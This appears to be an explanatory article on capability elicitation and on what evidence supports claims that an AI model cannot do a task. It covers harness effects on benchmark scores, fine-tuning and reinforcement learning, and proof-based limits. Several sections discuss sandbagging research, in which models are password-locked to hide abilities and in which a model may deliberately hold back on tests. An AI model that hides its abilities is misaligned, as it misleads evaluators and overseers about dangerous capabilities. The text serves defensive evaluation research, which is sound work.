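The best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%, and the better run cost about $19,000 instead of $26,000. The model scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning set to "none" than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning.

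The benefit of extra reasoning also depended on the harness. Going from low to maximum effort added 45 points in the Standard harness but less than one point in the Provider Adapter, where scores were already close to the ceiling. An evaluator who tries one elicitation method at a time can therefore badly misjudge how much each one helps. In the Standard harness, the model also did better with no reasoning than with a little.

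TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns that many news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two figures come from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. GPT-5.5's 0.4% doesn't show whether the model couldn't learn the games or kept losing what it had learned.

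Keeping a model's reasoning does not always matter this much. It made no detectable difference to the solve rate of Nguyen's small coding agent. This may be because a coding agent can reread its files, whereas the rules of these games are not written down unless the model records them. However, the models and tasks also differ in many other ways.

ARC Prize now reports both scores because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, and ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. The higher score is the relevant one for a claim that a model *cannot* play these games.

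### Models with a known hidden ability

Evaluators normally can't tell whether they have elicited everything a model can do, because they don't know its true ability. Greenblatt and colleagues solved this problem by hiding an ability themselves. They fine-tuned models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. Then they tried to recover the good performance without the password. This gives elicitation methods a positive control, because the researchers know how well the model can perform.

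Most of the models had about 7 billion parameters. The tasks included programming, competition mathematics and multiple-choice questions. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Recovering it on multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a full solution.

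Poor demonstrations worked less well, however many there were. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the locked model outperformed that model but often fell far below its own performance with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens some real safety tests. Anthropic, for example, had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

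The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which can be used when nobody can demonstrate the task but someone can recognise a correct answer. It recovered most of the hidden programming ability. It did much worse in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a 1-billion-parameter model that hardly ever solved a problem, so there were few correct answers to reward. Elicitation by reinforcement learning is therefore least reliable when a model scores near zero, which is when evaluators most need it.

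Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, used the same technique with a 70-billion-parameter model. Better prompts did not reliably recover the hidden performance, but fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of the tested task always did. Demonstrations of other tasks helped one locked model a great deal but barely helped another, which the researchers had locked on only one test.

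Real hidden abilities may be harder to recover than those of password-locked models. A password is a simple rule, and most of these models learned it late, through fine-tuning. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained very small models with the password rule from the start, unlocking them took two to four times as much data. A model that deliberately held back in a test might also resist elicitation in ways that a password-locked model does not.

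Taylor and colleagues also found that fine-tuning could improve a model's abilities as well as unlock hidden ones. A model with no hidden abilities gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions after fine-tuning on one demonstration. On a set of hacking challenges, the password raised a locked model's score by 13 points, while fine-tuning on a single demonstration raised it by about 35. The team kept whichever stage of training scored best on the test, which exaggerates such gains somewhat, but probably not by 20 points, so the demonstration seems to have both recovered the hidden ability and improved it.

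### Found or taught

Suppose the pump agent never places a correct order, but succeeds 90% of the time after fine-tuning on 50 example orders. The training may have brought out an ability the model already had or taught it a new one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a latent ability and a missing one can look identical before training. The difference matters for safety because someone with few resources may be able to bring out a latent ability, while teaching a missing one takes more data and computation.

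Researchers look at how much data the model needs, how quickly it improves and whether the improvement carries over to new tasks. Donoway and colleagues combine the first two in one measure. It uses the model's surprise at a correct answer, which is −log₂ of the probability the model gave that answer. A correct answer with a probability of 50% has a surprise of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 93% has a surprise of 0.1 bits. The excess description length (EDL) of training on n examples is

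EDL = (total surprise at the n answers, each measured before the model trains on it) − n × (trained model's average surprise at new answers)

For example, two models might start by guessing on yes-or-no questions, with a surprise of 1 bit per answer, and reach 0.1 bits after training on 100 examples. The first reaches 0.1 bits after two examples, so its total surprise is 2 × 1 + 98 × 0.1 = 11.8 bits. Subtracting 100 × 0.1 leaves an EDL of 1.8 bits. The second improves steadily over all 100 examples, so its total is about 55 bits and its EDL is about 45. Both models have the same scores before and after training, but the second absorbed about 25 times as much information from the examples.

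A single example can be enough when the model already knows a few possible rules, including the right one, and only needs to learn which to use. For instance, a model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and one example shows which kind of answer the evaluator wants. But when a task has many unfamiliar parts, the model must see an example of nearly every part before it can do the whole task reliably.

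Donoway and colleagues develop these ideas with mathematical toy models, but experimental results are consistent with them. *Bits That Count* reports that when a model already has an ability, a few bits in a single example can often unlock a large part of its best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, which have little room for a new skill, could close up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one.

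None of these signs is decisive. Fast learning may only mean that the model has learned the answer format, so Donoway and colleagues recommend measuring surprise on only the answer, not the words around it. A model can also learn a shortcut from one example. After one demonstration of tic-tac-toe, most of the models Taylor and colleagues tested won nearly every game, but their opponent always played the same way, so they could win by repeating the demonstrated moves. Testing them against a different opponent would show whether they had learned to play.

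Transfer between tasks is also an uncertain guide to whether a model has a hidden ability. In Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, demonstrations from one area of mathematics unlocked the others, as one would expect if the ability were hidden. But when Taylor and colleagues locked a model on a single test, training on other tasks did not restore the ability. And an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model gained 10 points on a reasoning test after a demonstration of programming.

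The evidence is strongest when several signs agree. If the pump agent improves immediately after three example orders and can then also buy valves and filters, it probably had most of the ability already. If it needs thousands of orders to improve and still fails with any product it hasn't seen, the training probably taught it a narrow skill.

### Tasks a model never solved before training

Reinforcement learning is a harder test because the model gets no demonstrations to copy. In 2025, Yue and colleagues found that models trained this way beat their base models when each had one attempt, but the base models did as well or better when each had many. They concluded that the training mostly makes models succeed more often on problems they could already sometimes solve.

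Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, looked for a counterexample. They used puzzles based on a 2010 computer game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured patterns on their tapes. They wrote new puzzles and invented a programming language for the solutions, so the model could not have seen either before. The 4-billion-parameter base model solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

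Ordinary reinforcement learning failed completely. The algorithm compares the rewards of several attempts at the same puzzle and makes the better ones more likely. If every attempt earns zero, the algorithm has no difference to learn from, so a floor effect blocks training as well as measurement. Sun and colleagues then rewarded partial progress, measured by the share of test cases a solution passed. The model began to learn but soon stopped improving, and fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its attempts produced a complete solution.

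Training succeeded when it began with partial credit and then rewarded only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps after the switch, then rose suddenly, and the trained model solved the whole test set.

The initial training probably mattered because it made complete solutions frequent enough to learn from. Each training step normally used 768 attempts. At a success rate of 1 in 100,000, fewer than 1% of training steps would contain a success, but at 1 in 1,000, more than half would.

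This is strong evidence that a model can go from no observed success to near-perfect performance without demonstrations. It is weaker evidence that the model completely lacked the ability at first, because 12,800 failed attempts, if independent, are still consistent with an average success rate of about 0.02%. Even so, training seems to have taught the model most of the ability, since it took hundreds of steps and hundreds of thousands of attempts.

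Sun and colleagues tested transfer on a different kind of task, writing programs that simulate bouncing balls. Trained models could handle harder versions and new combinations of familiar features, but they did badly when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

Other studies report new abilities on weaker evidence. *KARL* (2026) trained an agent to search for information and found that the agent's best result in two attempts was better, on average, than the base model's best in sixteen. Training could produce the same pattern just by making the base model's existing successes more frequent. For example, if training raises the success rate from 5% to 50%, the trained model succeeds at least once in two attempts 75% of the time, while the base model does so in sixteen attempts 56% of the time.

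*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) gave its agents 64 attempts per problem. After training on search tasks, the agent solved three mathematics problems that the base agent had never solved. It also failed three that the base agent had solved, so each solved 84 in total. Counting only the newly solved problems would have made chance variation look like a new ability. On one group of search tasks, the overall score rose slightly, from 77% to 81%.

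*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a way to reconcile these results. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning enabled models to solve problems that the base model had failed in all 128 attempts, but only when the original training had covered the task thinly and the practice problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Mathematics and programming tests often fail the first condition because models have already trained on a lot of similar material.

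Evaluators can also move a problem to that edge by helping the model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) used many attempts to find problems just out of the model's reach, then gave the model a teacher's guidance on a few of them. Once some attempts succeeded, reinforcement learning could continue the training. The trained models improved more consistently at 256 attempts than models trained without guidance. Some of that improvement clearly came from the teacher, which supplied part of the reasoning.

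These studies suggest that a model that scores zero in 128 attempts at a task may succeed after one well-designed training run. Showing that a model could not easily learn a task therefore requires separate evidence from showing that it cannot do the task now.

### Five grades of "cannot"

Evaluators can avoid much confusion by stating how strong a claim they are making.

| The model cannot do the task… | Evidence needed | What could overturn the claim |
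|---|---|---|
| within this budget | Enough failed runs, under stated limits, for a low upper bound | More runs, tokens or time |
| by prompting | Failures with many reasonable prompts and scaffolds | One reasonable prompt or scaffold that works |
| by light fine-tuning | No success on new tasks after training on a few good demonstrations | Better demonstrations or longer training |
| with this architecture | A proof about every model of this kind | A way of using the model that the proof does not cover |
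| and nor can any other agent | A proof that no solution exists or that essential information is missing | A change in the task, or a leak of the information |

Most published zero scores support only the first claim. For example, the small model's 0 of 256 workflows and METR's 0 of 15 mergeable code submissions both came from tests with little elicitation.

The right grade depends on who will use the model. If a company offers it only through an API without fine-tuning, "not by prompting" may cover most of what customers could do. If the company publishes the parameters, anyone can fine-tune the model. The AI Security Institute similarly uses elicitation to estimate what people with different skills and resources could get from a model.

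### Limits that follow from proofs

The last two grades need an argument that covers attempts nobody has made. One such argument concerns the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Each layer can do many operations in parallel, but the number of operations the model can do in sequence does not grow with the length of the input.

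*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, 2023) proves that if the precision of a transformer's internal numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length, everything it can compute in one pass belongs to the class TC⁰. Circuits of a fixed depth can solve the problems in this class.

Working out the final order of five cups in a row from a long list of instructions for reordering them probably lies outside that class. If TC⁰ is smaller than a related class called NC¹, as most specialists believe but nobody has proved, no fixed-depth transformer can solve this problem for lists of every length in a single pass.

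Written reasoning removes the obstacle by supplying the sequential steps that the layers lack. If the model writes down the order of the cups after each instruction, it only has to apply one instruction to the latest order at each step, which takes the same small amount of work however many instructions there are. Merrill and Sabharwal later showed that, under mild assumptions, a number of written steps proportional to the input length is enough for this kind of problem.

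The theorem concerns lists of unlimited length, so a particular model may still handle 10 or 50 rearrangements in one pass. Circuits of fixed depth can add long lists of numbers, so the theorem doesn't explain why the models in Sinha and colleagues' tests could add only a few without written reasoning. That limit must come from what the models learned. Most agents can write as they work, so a proof about a single pass does little to explain a zero on an agent benchmark.

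Missing information limits how well any agent can do. Anand and colleagues created such a case by modifying their eight-operation workflow, in which the agent must pick the code that matches a register's current value to carry out each operation. In the modified version, the software gives all the registers in use new random values after each successful operation and doesn't always reveal them. When the values are hidden, the agent can only guess, because they are unrelated to anything in the history.

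If each list has b codes and the agent can see the values for v of the eight choices, its chance of completing the workflow is at most

(1/b)^(8 − v)

The team tested this with the program that tracks every register perfectly and had solved all the ordinary tasks:

| When the software reveals the values | Choices with values visible | Highest possible success rate, 4 codes | Highest possible success rate, 8 codes | Observed, both list lengths together |
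|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every operation | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After every second operation | 4 | 1 in 256 | 1 in 4,096 | 0.29% |
| After every fourth operation | 2 | 1 in 4,096 | 1 in 262,144 | 0% |
| Only at the start | 1 | 1 in 16,384 | 1 in 2,097,152 | 0% |

With the values visible only at the start, even perfect tracking succeeds with a probability of at most 4⁻⁷, or 1 in 16,384. No prompt, model or training could exceed that bound under the same rules. Anand and colleagues stress that a lucky guesser would still succeed eventually. An evaluator would need about 49,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. The bound assumes that one wrong choice ends the run, so it doesn't apply to an agent that may retry.

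### What positive evidence of incapacity looks like

Without a proof that a model cannot do a task, evaluators need results they would expect from an incapable model but not from a faulty test or weak elicitation. A long list of failures is not enough, because any of the three could produce it.

Performance at the level of guessing can be evidence that a model cannot do a task. Suppose a model must pick the right code from lists of four and succeeds in 100 of 400 cases. Its success rate is 25%, with a margin of error of about 4 points. Unlike a zero, this score is well above the floor, and it rules out any substantial skill at choosing codes under that protocol. If the rate stays at 25% with different prompts, restated rules and more room to reason, hidden skill becomes unlikely. The evaluator still has to show that a capable model does better through the same interface, because a fault that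 hid the register values would also make every model guess.

The number of examples a model needs to learn a task is further evidence of whether it already had the ability. If it needs as many as a similar model known to lack the ability, it probably had little of the ability beforehand. A model that lacked only the answer format would improve after a few examples.

Failed elicitation is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability if the same method works on models known to have it. Suppose a method recovers the hidden ability in 95% of password-locked models, but fails on a new model that evaluators thought had a 50% chance of hiding the ability. If the method never produces success in a model without the ability, the chance that the new model has it falls to about 5%. This calculation assumes that naturally hidden abilities are as easy to recover as locked ones. If the method would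 recover just half of the naturally hidden ones, the chance falls only to 33%.

Strictly speaking, no number of failures proves that a model cannot do a task, since the next prompt might work. But this is true of almost any system that generates text at random. A language model normally gives every possible token a nonzero probability, so it has some chance of writing any answer, including a correct proof of a theorem far beyond its understanding. If that counts as being able to do the task, even an untrained model can do nearly everything, and the word "can" is no longer useful for distinguishing one model from another.

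Stating the success rate and the methods tried avoids this problem. Evidence can support a claim such as "This model completes fewer than 1% of these orders with any of our 40 prompts, or after fine-tuning on 100 correct examples", and one good counterexample can overturn it. The sceptic may still be right that a 41st prompt would work. That possibility deserves more weight if the first 40 prompts were similar, if the last several were still improving the results, or if a wrong conclusion would do serious harm.
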